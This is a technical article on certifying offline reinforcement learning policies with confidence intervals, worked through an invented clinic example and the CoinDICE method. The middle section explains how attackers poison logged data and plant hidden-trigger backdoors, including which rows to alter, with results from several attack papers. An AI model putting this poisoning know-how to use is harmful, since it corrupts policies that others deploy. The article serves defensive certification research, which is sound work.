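# Certifying the value of offline reinforcement learning policies with confidence intervals

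## What is certified, and what the logged data can show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next, so as to collect as much reward as possible. Usually the program learns by trying something, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it has to produce a decision rule using only a fixed log of decisions that somebody else made and their results. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medical treatment as an example. Hospitals hold records of what physicians did and what happened afterwards, and it would be unsafe to let a half-trained program experiment on patients.

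Whoever approves the finished rule also has only the log as evidence. A clinic, for example, wants to know how well the rule will perform before using it to treat patients. It may want a lower bound on that performance rather than just a best guess, and it may want the bound to hold even if somebody tampers with the system. Researchers call the search for a bound that survives tampering robustness certification.

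### A clinic with two actions

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, a distribution of starting states, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on earlier history.

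In an invented example, a clinic sees each patient once a week and takes one reading, which is 6 if the patient is ill and 4 if the patient is well. The physician then treats the patient or waits. The reward for the week is 1 if the reading is 4 and 0 if it is 6. An ill patient is well a week later with probability 0.9 if treated and 0.5 if not. A well patient stays well with probability 0.9, treated or not. Every patient is ill at the first visit.

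A transition is one row of the clinic's records (state, action, reward, next state), and a trajectory is the whole sequence of transitions for one patient. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The policy being evaluated here treats whenever the reading is above 5.

A discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ weeks ahead by $\gamma^t$. The policy value is the expected discounted total, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t]$, which is 8.1 for the clinic's policy. The Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected discounted total after starting in state $s$, taking action $a$ now and following the policy from then on. For an ill patient it is 8.1 if the physician treats now and 7.74 if the physician waits a week first, so waiting lowers the expected total by 0.36.

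Many papers multiply the value by $1-\gamma$. The weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this normalised value, $\rho(\pi)$, is a weighted average of the weekly rewards. For the clinic it is 0.81. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) states its intervals in this form, while *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses the plain total over a fixed number of steps. Comparing two published limits therefore requires checking which form each one uses.

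In this clinic a policy affects the value only through $q$, the chance that an ill patient is well a week later. Solving the equations for the two states gives

$$\rho=\frac{0.9\,q}{1-0.9\,(0.9-q)},$$

from which the reader can check the normalised values below.

### What the log can settle

Suppose the log covers 200 patients for five weeks each, or 1,000 transitions. The physicians treated ill patients in 50 transitions and waited in 350; they treated well patients in 60 and waited in 540. The policy they followed, which produced the log, is the behaviour policy. The rule of treating above 5 is the target policy. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the target policy's value from the behaviour policy's data.

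The average reward in the log is 0.60, which is not the value of either policy. The physicians' normalised value is 0.72 ($q=0.55$). The log stops after five weeks, so it overweights the early period when everyone is ill, and most of its ill patients went without the treatment that the target policy would give them. An evaluator therefore has to reweight each row by the correction ratio, which is the target policy's share of discounted time in that state-action pair divided by the pair's share of the log. The target policy spends 19% of its discounted time treating ill patients, against 5% of the log, so the ratio is 3.8. It spends the other 81% waiting with well patients, against 54% of the log, so the ratio is 1.5. The remaining rows get weight zero, and the reweighted average reward is 0.81. In a real problem these ratios are unknown, and estimating them is most of the work.

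Reweighting cannot supply data on treatments that were never given. If the physicians had never treated an ill patient, the log would look the same whether the treatment always worked or never did. The target policy is worth 0.83 in the first case and 0 in the second, and no calculation on that log could narrow this range, even with a million more rows of the same kind. An online learner could try the treatment and observe the result. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the offline problem is harder because the learner cannot do this.

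A log's data support is the set of states and actions it contains often enough to judge. (Much of the literature calls this "coverage", a word that statisticians also use for something else, explained below.) Judging one policy requires support only for what that policy does. The clinic needs no records of treating well patients, because the target policy never treats them. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, measures support this way, along the target policy's path, and considers it the binding limit offline. Where support is poor, he advises reporting an interval for the value and delaying deployment until more data arrive.

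### What a 95% interval promises

Even with support, fifty rows are not many. Suppose 45 of the 50 treated patients were well a week later, and 486 of the 540 well patients left untreated stayed well. The estimate is then exactly 0.81, but another 200 patients would have given somewhat different counts. A rough normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.83.

The 95% describes the procedure used to compute the interval. If many clinics collected logs of this kind and each computed its interval in the same way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true policy value. This long-run frequency is the coverage probability. As *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains, an interval already computed either contains the true value or does not, so the 95% is not the probability that this policy's value lies between 0.79 and 0.83. *The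 fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces this misreading to a confusion between what one knows before seeing the data and what one knows afterwards. The misreading is common even among people with long experience, according to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. To attach a probability to the value itself, an analyst has to add a prior distribution, which is an assumption about which values were plausible before seeing the data.

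Someone who approves a hundred policies on independent 95% intervals should expect about five of the intervals to miss the policy's true value, and cannot identify those five from the intervals alone.

The confidence interval also depends on the assumptions behind the calculation. Dai and colleagues assume, to simplify the exposition, that the rows are independent draws from one distribution, and say that their results may extend to long trajectories that quickly forget their starting point. The clinic's data fit neither case, because each patient contributes five successive rows. If the physicians gave the treatment to patients they privately judged stronger, the 95% coverage fails for a different reason, and a larger log would not fix this.

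A safety decision usually depends only on the lower end of the interval. A one-sided lower confidence limit puts the whole 5% of permitted error at that end. In the clinic, this limit is still about 0.79.

### Estimate, limit and certificate

In an observation attack, the attacker changes the readings the deployed policy receives, but not the patient's condition. In *CROP*, a framework for certifying policies, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) let the attacker add a shift $\delta_t$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ to the observation at every decision. The reward and the next state still depend on the true state and the policy's action.

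In the clinic, a shift smaller than 1 doesn't change the policy's decision, because a reading of 6 stays above 5. A shift of 1.5 lowers the reading to 4.5, and the policy waits. If the attacker does this every week, $q$ drops to 0.5 and the value to 0.70, slightly below what the physicians achieved without any program. The interval from 0.79 to 0.83 was correct for the policy when nobody was attacking it.

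So there are three different things an analyst might mean by "this policy is worth about 0.8". A point estimate, $\hat\rho(D)=0.81$, is one number from one log $D$, and it carries no guarantee about anything. A lower confidence limit $L$ satisfies

$$\Pr_{D}\big[L(D)\le\rho(\pi)\big]\ge 0.95,$$

where the probability runs over the logs that the clinic might have collected. A certificate for attacks of size $\varepsilon$ has to satisfy something stronger:

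$$\Pr_{D,\Delta}\Big[C(D,\Delta)\le\min_{\|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon}\rho_{\delta}(\pi')\Big]\ge 0.95,$$

where $\rho_\delta$ is the normalised value under the sequence of shifts $\delta$.

Certification takes the minimum over possible attacks without assigning them probabilities, so an attack that few intruders would think of counts as much as an obvious one. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) also defines the task as finding a lower bound over every feasible sequence of perturbations.

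The $\Delta$ and the prime on $\pi'$ appear because the usual methods certify a smoothed policy, which adds random Gaussian noise to its observation before choosing an action. With noise of standard deviation 1, the clinic's policy treats an ill patient 84% of the time. Its value is 0.80 without an attack and 0.75 under the worst attack of size 1.5. For this clinic, those figures come from a table of the normal distribution. For a neural network with many inputs, the analyst must average over a finite number of noise samples, which adds a second source of chance error besides the log.

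A lower bound of 0.74 would therefore hold for the smoothed policy but not for the original, whose value the same attacker can reduce to 0.70. If a clinic certifies the smoothed policy but installs the original, the bound does not apply to the policy it is using.

Testing a policy against attacks does not certify its worst-case value. The lowest value seen across a hundred attacks is at or above the true worst case, apart from measurement error, whereas a certificate must be at or below it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise distinguishes robustness guarantees from attacks that merely failed. The two figures are still useful together, as when Wu and colleagues compare their certified bounds with the rewards left after actual attacks and conclude that the bound is tight where the gap is small.

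Two certificates for "attacks of size 1.5" may cover different attacks. Wu and colleagues allow the full shift at every step, while Li and colleagues give the attacker one budget for the whole trajectory. If that budget is 1.5 in ordinary Euclidean length, the attacker in the clinic can hide an illness at two visits, which takes a total of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, but not at three, which takes $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. A bound proved for an attacker with a single budget may fail badly against one who can make the full shift at every step.

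Some certificates cover the policy's action rather than its reward. They give a radius within which no shift of the observation changes the action in a particular state. At a reading of 6, no shift smaller than 1 changes the action of the clinic's original policy. Wu and colleagues provide certificates for both action and reward.

### The two places of attack

The attacker at the clinic's measuring device acts after deployment. An attacker can also poison the data earlier, by altering, adding or removing records in the log before anyone trains or evaluates a policy on them. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats interference at test time and poisoning at training time as separate threat models, and *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) divides attacks on reinforcement learning the same way.

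Observation attacks and poisoning require different proofs. An observation attack leaves the log intact, so the analyst can still use it to estimate how patients respond, then work out what a bounded shift could do. With poisoning, that estimate itself may be wrong. The 95% in both formulas above depends on the rows of $D$ having come from the clinic's real patients. If someone has rewritten some of those rows, a procedure that treats them all as genuine can report a high lower limit for a bad policy.

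Yao and Du (2023), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, seek a lower bound on the reward that a smoothed version of an already trained policy earns while an attacker shifts its observations by at most $\varepsilon$. They aim to compute this bound from logged transitions alone, without first running the policy in its environment, by applying the interval procedure of Dai and colleagues to the smoothed policy.

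Yao and Du's method does not defend against poisoned data. It takes the log as given, and no step detects false records or limits their weight. In one experiment, they perturb some of the logged observations themselves, but they do this to train a policy that tolerates attacks better. Certificates against poisoning are a separate line of work, in which the size of an attack is the number of trajectories or transitions the attacker may change.

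## How tampered data and observations mislead an offline-trained policy

Changing 21 of the clinic's 1,000 records is enough to make a learner stop treating ill patients. This happens because of how offline algorithms compute values, and the same reasons apply equally to much larger problems.

### How one false record spreads

Most offline algorithms learn the Q-function by going through the log many times. For each row $(s,a,r,s')$ the learner computes a target,

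$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

and moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards it. The gap $y-Q(s,a)$ is the temporal-difference error. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a row's influence on the learned Q-function grows in proportion to this gap, so an attacker gains most by altering rows where it is large.

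The target adds the reward to the learner's own discounted estimate for the next state, which it built in the same way from the estimate for the state after that. A false reward therefore raises the estimate for its own state and then, over repeated passes, for the states that lead there. Each step back multiplies the error by $\gamma$. With a discount of 0.99, a false reward of 1 adds $0.99^{10}\approx0.90$ to the start state's value if it is ten steps ahead, and 0.37 if it is a hundred steps ahead. These figures assume that the policy is certain to reach the false row's state and action, and that the log has no other row for that pair. If the log also has nine untampered rows for the pair, the learner averages the false reward down to 0.1, and a start state ten steps back gains only 0.09.

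The maximum in the target adds its own bias. Suppose two actions are equally good, and the learner's estimate of each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is too high three times in four, so the maximum is 0.5 too high on average. With ten such actions, the excess is almost 1. This excess then enters the target for the previous state, where another maximum adds more. An attacker can exploit this by making a single bad action look good, because the maximum will select it. An evaluator judging a fixed policy uses that policy's own action instead of the maximum, so this bias affects learning more than evaluation, although false rewards spread backward in both.

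A false row shifts the estimate for an action more when the log has fewer accurate rows for that action. In the clinic's log, 45 of the 50 treated ill patients were well a week later. Suppose that 175 of the 350 untreated ones also recovered. If an attacker rewrites 21 of the 45 successes as failures, the recovery rate appears to be 48% with treatment and 50% without it, so the learner chooses to wait. To get the same result by rewriting failures as recoveries among the untreated patients, the attacker would have to change 141 rows.

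Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, connect this to a known error bound. If $C$ is the largest correction ratio, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $e$ the learner's fitting error on the log, the learned policy's Q-values fall short of the best possible ones by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,C}{1-\gamma}\,e$$

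on average. In the clinic $C$ is 3.8, from the thinly recorded treatment of ill patients. For a sequence of $l$ steps, Zhou and colleagues replace $C$ with $C^l$. That step assumes that the policy never picks an action more than $C$ times as often as the log does in the same state, and the clinic is a counterexample: the target policy treats every ill patient and the physicians treated one in eight, a ratio of 8. But the growth with length is real. A patient who is ill and treated three weeks running is $8^3=512$ times as likely under the target policy as under the physicians', so the log will hardly ever show one.

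An online learner would detect the mistake after treating a few more patients, but an offline learner can only train on the altered data. Many offline algorithms penalize actions that are rare in the log, but *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that these algorithms assume the records are genuine. A forged row therefore counts as support for the action it records.

### What the attacker changes, and how to count it

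Before computing a certificate, an analyst has to decide which changes it will cover and in what unit to measure them.

| What changes | What the attacker controls | What the attacker needs to know | Unit of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The reward entries in the log | The log, but not the learning algorithm | Largest single change, and total change |
| Recorded actions | The action entries in the log | States and actions, and some examples of good decisions | Number of rows |
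| Transitions | The stored log, after collection | At worst, everything | Rows added, deleted or altered |
| Trajectories | The collection itself | At worst, everything | Trajectories added, deleted or altered |
| Hidden trigger | The log, and later the deployed policy's observations | The log | Share of rows, and steps with the trigger showing |
| Observations | The sensor or its link, after deployment | For the worst shift, the policy itself | Length of the shift, per step or per episode |

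The attacker's knowledge affects how likely an attack is, but not what the certificate has to cover.

Which of two attacks counts as larger depends on the unit used to measure them. In the clinic, an attacker can make the learner choose waiting over treatment by lowering the average recorded reward for treating ill patients by a little over 0.56, or about 28 in total over 50 rows. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) limit both the largest change to any one reward and the sum of all changes in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Without a limit on individual changes, the attacker can subtract 29 from the reward in one row. If each reward can change by at most 1, the attacker needs 29 rows. Both attacks change the rewards by the same total, but the second alters 29 times as many rows. Qiu and colleagues instead limit the sum of squared changes, which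 makes the single-row attack larger, at 841 compared with 29.

"Action poisoning" has two meanings in the literature. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes it as manipulating an agent's action before it takes effect, which requires access to a running system. In a fixed log, it means altering the recorded action. Changing the record from "untreated" to "treated" for 32 untreated patients who stayed ill would mislead the clinic's learner, even though every reading and reward in the log would still be true.

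Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separate tampering during collection from tampering afterwards. An attacker who interferes while the physicians are still at work changes what happens next, so one intervention can alter the rest of a patient's record. They therefore count those attacks in trajectories. Afterwards, a changed row leaves its neighbours as they were, and they count transitions. (It may also leave a trace, because the row's "next state" no longer matches the start of the patient's following row.)

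A count of altered rows does not convert well into a count of altered patients. Nine invented patients, each treated for five weeks without recovering, would reverse the learner's choice, as would 21 altered rows. At five rows per patient, a certificate for 21 altered rows covers only four completely rewritten patients. In a robot simulation with 1,000-step episodes, it does not cover even one completely rewritten episode. A certificate for nine altered patients does cover any nine altered rows, because those rows belong to at most nine patients.

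To create a backdoor, an attacker plants rows in the training data that teach the policy to act badly when a particular pattern, the hidden trigger, appears in its observation. The attacker must then produce that pattern after deployment. The policy behaves normally at all other times, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

Some attacks fit none of the rows above. *TrojanTO* (2025) plants a backdoor by modifying an already trained model, so training on clean data does not prevent it.

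### What the attacks have achieved

Most of the experiments use D4RL, a public collection of logged data. It includes data from three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D) and a driving simulator, CARLA.

The best-known result on hidden triggers comes from *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022; IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024). They replaced 10% of the rows in four datasets and trained agents with nine offline algorithms. Without the trigger, the agents lost 3.4% of their performance on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, which is 2% of a robot episode and about a tenth of a typical drive, average returns fell by 63.2% on Hopper, 53.9% on HalfCheetah, 64.7% on Walker2D and 47.4% on the driving task.

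Every algorithm's returns fell, by at least 44% on average. The smallest drop was for an offline version of soft actor-critic, which had learned so little on HalfCheetah and the driving task that its returns there could not fall much further. Further training on clean data barely helped, changing returns under the trigger by between −0.9% and 8.1%. On the driving task, a detection method that looks for poisoned rows as a separate cluster in the network's internal activations found all of them when the agent had learned by conservative Q-learning (CQL), but none when it had learned by batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). Finding no poisoned rows with this method is therefore weak evidence that a log is clean.

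The reported damage seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up, so it would be unwise to treat any one figure as typical for a given share of bad rows. Gong and colleagues report that a 20-step trigger cuts a CQL agent's return on HalfCheetah from 4,700 to 1,710. When Zhao and colleagues reran the attack with the same task, algorithm and trigger length, the return fell only from 4,695 to 4,576. Their own attack, which alters 5% of the rows, cut a CQL agent's return on Walker2D from 3,430 to 452 when the trigger appeared every ten steps, but only to 3,166 when it appeared every twenty. Doubling the share of altered rows to 10% cut the Walker2D agent's return to 2,382 even without a trigger, a drop that an ordinary test would catch.

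An attacker who only wants a bad policy doesn't need a trigger. Zhou and colleagues altered 1% of the rows, mostly keeping each change within 5% of the original values, and targeted behaviour that was already rare in the log. Returns fell by 83% on average across four algorithms and four tasks, or by 90% when the attacker could use features from a trained network to find the rare behaviour. One of the four algorithms was behaviour cloning, which copies the logged actions. It has no value estimates to spread errors backward, yet it did as badly as the others, so that spread cannot be the whole explanation. Because the loss is so large for such small changes, and given the trouble with BAFFLE, the experiment needs an independent rerun before anyone relies on the figure.

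Tests that corrupt data at random understate the damage an attacker can do. In the most damaging setting that Qiu and colleagues tried on Walker2D, random noise lowered a CQL agent's return from 3,718 to 3,152, while their directed changes lowered it to 681. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) lost less, falling from 1,779 to 1,197. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap when only the rewards were corrupted. Flipping the sign of 30% of the rewards at random cut the summed score over six tests from 488 to 414, while their attack, with the same budget, cut it to 331. On one HalfCheetah dataset, however, an older method adapted from online learning did more damage, leaving a score of 1.7 compared with 37.8 for theirs.

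*Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a short paper at the AAMAS conference, tests an attacker that cannot see the rewards. The attacker sees only states and actions, plus a small set of expert decisions from which it learns what good actions look like. It ranks each step by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one member adds to a group's result, averaged over all the groups it could join. It then replaces the most important actions. The attack cut a CQL agent's score on HalfCheetah from 92.8 to 18.7 and an IQL agent's score on Walker2D from 109.9 to 25.7.

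The attack by He and colleagues, which does not use rewards, performed about as well as a comparison attack that does. It did better by 1.1 to 3.1 points in five of the six tests, which is within the reported spread, and slightly worse in the sixth. These results support the view that an attacker loses very little effectiveness when the rewards are hidden, but not the paper's claim that its method surpasses existing ones. In one test, replacing actions at random did almost as much damage as the method. The paper does not give the share of actions altered, so the drops it reports cannot be compared with the 1% and 10% figures above.

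In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra et al. (2025) planted triggers in demonstration data without rewards. They needed only to observe the deployed policy's outputs.

| Algorithm | Attacked by |
|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | Gong and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues; Qiu and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues; He and colleagues |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | Gong and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; Qiu and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues; He and colleagues |
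| Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) | Gong and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues; Qiu and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues; He and colleagues |
| BEAR | Gong and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues; Qiu and colleagues |
| Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) | Gong and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |
| Behaviour cloning | Gong and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues; Kalra et al. |
| TD3+BC | Gong and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
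| PLAS-P, offline soft actor-critic | Gong and colleagues |
| ReBRAC | Xu and colleagues |
| Decision Transformer | He and colleagues; *TrojanTO* |

### Choosing the threat to certify against

The right threat model depends on who can alter the data, and when. A hospital that trains on its own well-guarded records but monitors patients through networked devices should worry mainly about altered observations. If outside raters supply the rewards and the hospital records everything else, a threat model that limits only changes to rewards may be enough. A developer who downloads a finished dataset has to assume that the publisher could have edited any row, and should measure tampering by the number of transitions changed. The developer should also consider hidden triggers if the publisher or an accomplice could later influence the deployed policy's observations.

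When many parties contribute whole episodes, the trajectory is the natural unit for measuring tampering, and the number of corrupted trajectories a certificate tolerates should reflect how many one party contributes. If twenty hospitals each send data on ten patients, with one trajectory per patient, a single dishonest hospital can corrupt ten trajectories, so a certificate that tolerates only nine does not cover this case.

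A certificate against one of these threats does not guarantee robustness to another. Suppose the attacker has rewritten the 21 treatment outcomes, and the learner has concluded that the clinic should always wait. That policy ignores the reading, so shifting the observation cannot change its action. An analyst could correctly certify it against observation attacks of any size, even though its value is 0.70 and the clinic could have had 0.81.

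Suppose the log is clean and the learner has chosen to treat patients whose reading is above 5. An analyst could certify that an attacker could not have changed this choice by rewriting any 19 outcomes in the log. But after deployment, a shift of 1.5 in the reading still makes the policy wait, and its value drops to the same 0.70.

Both kinds of certificate can fail to protect against hidden triggers. Gong and colleagues trained agents that performed almost normally until a trigger appeared, so a lower bound on value that assumes untampered observations could be correct for these agents and still not hold once the trigger is present. A certificate against small observation shifts may not cover the trigger either, because on the robots the trigger replaced three velocity readings with fixed values, no matter how much this changed them.

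## Computing a confidence interval for policy value from logged data

Suppose every row of the clinic's log accurately records what happened to a patient. The interval of 0.79 to 0.83 came from counting recoveries, which works because the problem has only two states. When a policy uses fifty measurements, the same state rarely occurs twice, so the analyst needs a method that doesn't rely on counts. The available methods differ in what information they require about the physicians' policy and in how strongly they guarantee 95% coverage.

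### Weighting whole trajectories

The traditional approach treats each patient's trajectory as one observation. The analyst multiplies its total reward by an importance weight,

$$\omega=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the target policy, $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy and $H$ the number of steps. If the target policy is three times as likely as the physicians to produce a trajectory, that trajectory counts three times. The mean of the weighted totals is then right on average.

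A concentration inequality limits how far such a mean is likely to stray from its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest, applies to $m$ independent terms between 0 and $b$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\omega_iJ_i\;-\;b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $J_i$ is the total reward of trajectory $i$. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, cite work by Philip Thomas and colleagues from 2015 for intervals of this type. The guarantee is attractive because it holds for any number of trajectories, however small.

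A large $b$ can make the interval too wide to be useful. Suppose the target policy always picks one action, the log takes that action half the time, and total rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each matching step doubles the weight, so weights reach $2^H$ after $H$ steps. With 10,000 trajectories and 5% permitted error, the margin is about 0.024 for one step, 0.39 for five and 12.5 for ten. Because the policy's value must lie between 0 and 1, subtracting 12.5 from the estimate gives a useless lower limit. At ten steps, only about ten of the 10,000 trajectories match the target policy throughout, and the rest have weight zero. Analysts can reduce this problem with step-by-step weights or inequalities that use the observed variance, but Feng and colleagues still consider long horizons the main weakness of the approach.

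The clinic's physicians treated one ill patient in eight, so on average only about 11 of the 200 patients would receive what the target policy prescribes for all five weeks. Those five weeks also carry only 41% of the discounted weight ($1-0.9^5$). Because rewards are never negative, the five-week total gives a valid lower limit on the policy's value, but that limit could never exceed 0.41, even though the policy's value is 0.81.

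### From the Q-function to the correction ratio

CoinDICE, the method of Dai and colleagues, avoids the product by using one correction ratio per state-action pair. The largest ratio in the clinic example is 3.8, whereas the product for a patient who is ill and treated for five weeks is $8^5=32{,}768$. The analyst also doesn't need to know how the physicians chose treatments.

The derivation begins with a linear programme, which is a problem of minimising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities:

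$$\rho(\pi)=\min_Q\,(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s_0,a_0)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(s,a)\ge\mathbb{E}[r+\gamma Q(s',a')\mid s,a]\ \text{ for every }(s,a).$$

The target policy selects the actions $a_0$ and $a'$. Repeatedly substituting the inequality into its own right-hand side adds up the policy's future rewards, so any $Q$ that satisfies the inequality is at least as large as the true $Q^\pi$ everywhere. Since $Q^\pi$ itself satisfies it with equality, $Q^\pi$ is the minimum. In the clinic example, this gives $0.1\times8.1=0.81$.

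Next, attach a multiplier $d(s,a)\ge0$ to each inequality, as a price for violating it. At the solution, $d(s,a)$ is the target policy's share of discounted time in that pair, which equals the correction ratio $\tau$ times the pair's share of the log, $d^{\mathcal D}$. Substituting $\tau\,d^{\mathcal D}$ for $d$ turns the sum into an average over logged rows:

$$\rho(\pi)=\min_Q\max_{\tau\ge0}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s_0,a_0)]+\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathcal D}}\big[\tau(s,a)\,(r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a))\big].$$

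This expression is the Lagrangian. It gives an unbiased estimate if either $Q$ or $\tau$ is exactly right. A correct $Q$ makes the last bracket average zero for each pair, whatever $\tau$ is, and a correct $\tau$ makes the $Q$ terms cancel, which leaves the reweighted average reward. In practice both are slightly wrong, and the remaining error depends on both errors together.

### Fewer constraints, and an error in the unsafe direction

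A large problem has far too many state-action pairs to impose one constraint for each. Dai and colleagues replace them with $p$ constraints, one for each component of a feature map $\phi(s,a)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=0,\qquad \Delta=(1-\gamma)\,\phi(s_0,a_0)+\tau(s,a)\big(\gamma\,\phi(s',a')-\phi(s,a)\big).$$

Each constraint requires the policy's average value of a feature to equal the contribution from first visits plus the contribution from later visits. In the clinic example, one feature is 1 for "ill and treated" and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of time the policy spends there. For the target policy this share is 0.19, with 0.10 from first visits and 0.09 from later visits at which the patient is ill. With one such feature for each state-action pair, the constraints are equivalent to the original ones.

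With fewer features, the calculation restricts $Q$ to combinations $\beta^\top\phi$ and returns a relaxed value $\tilde\rho$. Dai and colleagues prove that

$$0\le\tilde\rho-\rho\le2\min_\beta\max_{s,a}\big|Q^\pi(s,a)-\beta^\top\phi(s,a)\big|,$$

provided the features can represent a constant. The left-hand side matters most for certification. Dropping constraints can only raise a maximum, so poor features always make the policy look better than it is. An extreme case is the clinic with only a constant feature. The constraints then require the shares of time to add up to 1, and nothing stops the calculation from giving all of it to well patients. The relaxed value is 1 for a policy worth 0.81.

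An interval can therefore cover $\tilde\rho$ every time and still miss the policy's true value. Dai and colleagues set this error to zero in their analysis and say it can be added back. To add it back, an analyst must bound how badly the features fit the unknown $Q^\pi$ and subtract twice that bound from the lower limit. In the constant-feature case the theorem allows an error of 1.36, which is more than the whole range of possible values.

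### Reweighting the rows

So far the calculation gives a point estimate. To get an interval, Dai and colleagues ask how much the answer changes if the log's rows count slightly more or less than they do. Normally each of the $n$ rows has weight $1/n$. They allow every set of weights $w$ within a small divergence of these, where a divergence measures how different two distributions are. With the chi-squared divergence the condition is

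$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(nw_i-1)^2\le\frac{\xi}{n}.$$

Each allowed $w$ gives its own policy value, and the lowest and highest of these are the confidence limits.

The choice of $\xi$ follows from the simpler case of an ordinary average. If the sample variance is $s^2$, the smallest and largest reweighted averages lie $\sqrt{\xi s^2/n}$ below and above the ordinary one, unless reaching them would require negative weights. Setting $\xi=3.84$, the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, therefore gives the usual 1.96 standard errors on either side. Dai and colleagues prove that the same $\xi$ works for policy value, even though that value is the solution of an optimisation problem. Older results for problems with $p$ constraints would have required $p$ degrees of freedom, so with ten constraints $\xi$ would be 18.3 and the interval more than twice as wide.

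In the clinic, the lower limit counts each of the five failed treatments about 1.5 times, each of the 54 relapses among untreated well patients about 1.2 times, and each success slightly less than once. This reweighting lowers the recovery rate from 0.90 to 0.85, the chance of staying well from 0.90 to 0.88, and the value from 0.81 to 0.79. For a one-sided 95% limit, $\xi$ is 2.71.

Writing $\ell=\tau r+\beta^\top\Delta$ for one row's contribution, the two limits are

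$$l_n=\min_\beta\max_{\tau\ge0}\min_{w}\mathbb{E}_w[\ell],\qquad u_n=\max_{\tau\ge0}\min_\beta\max_{w}\mathbb{E}_w[\ell].$$

The search over $w$ has a closed-form solution, even though there is one weight per row. If the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence defines the allowed set, the weights for the lower limit are proportional to $e^{-\ell/\lambda}$, and the analyst adjusts $\lambda$ until the divergence reaches its limit. The practical algorithm represents $Q$ and $\tau$ with neural networks, updates both by gradient steps, and recomputes the weights only occasionally.

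The KL version uses half the quantile, 1.92, because the KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence when the weights are nearly equal. Using 1.92 in a chi-squared implementation gives an interval with about 83% coverage instead of 95%.

Yao and Du reuse this reweighting for a smoothed policy, but it represents only chance variation in which rows the log contains. An attacker who rewrites rows can change the data in ways that no such reweighting represents.

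### How well the intervals cover in tests

Dai and colleagues compare CoinDICE with three intervals built on importance weighting. All three weight the logged trajectories step by step to get one estimate per trajectory. One then applies the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance, another uses Student's t-test, and the third uses a bias-corrected bootstrap. For each setting, Dai and colleagues draw 200 datasets and count how many intervals contain the true value.

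The simplest test is a choice between two actions with no later consequences. The target policy picks the better action 95% of the time and the behaviour policy 55%. CoinDICE's coverage is close to the intended level and its intervals are narrow. The t-test and the bootstrap also come close to that level, but do worse with little data.

The differences grow in sequential problems. FrozenLake is a small grid on which the agent often slips, and Taxi is a passenger-delivery task with 2,000 states. Dai and colleagues use a discount of 0.99 and trajectories of 100 and 500 steps. On FrozenLake the target policy is worth 0.74 and the behaviour policy only 0.24, so the estimate has to correct for a large difference between them. CoinDICE gives more accurate coverage and narrower intervals than the baselines on both tasks. The paper plots the results as curves and gives no table of coverage rates.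 With 200 trials, the standard error at 95% coverage is about 1.5 percentage points, so small departures from the intended level could be due to chance.

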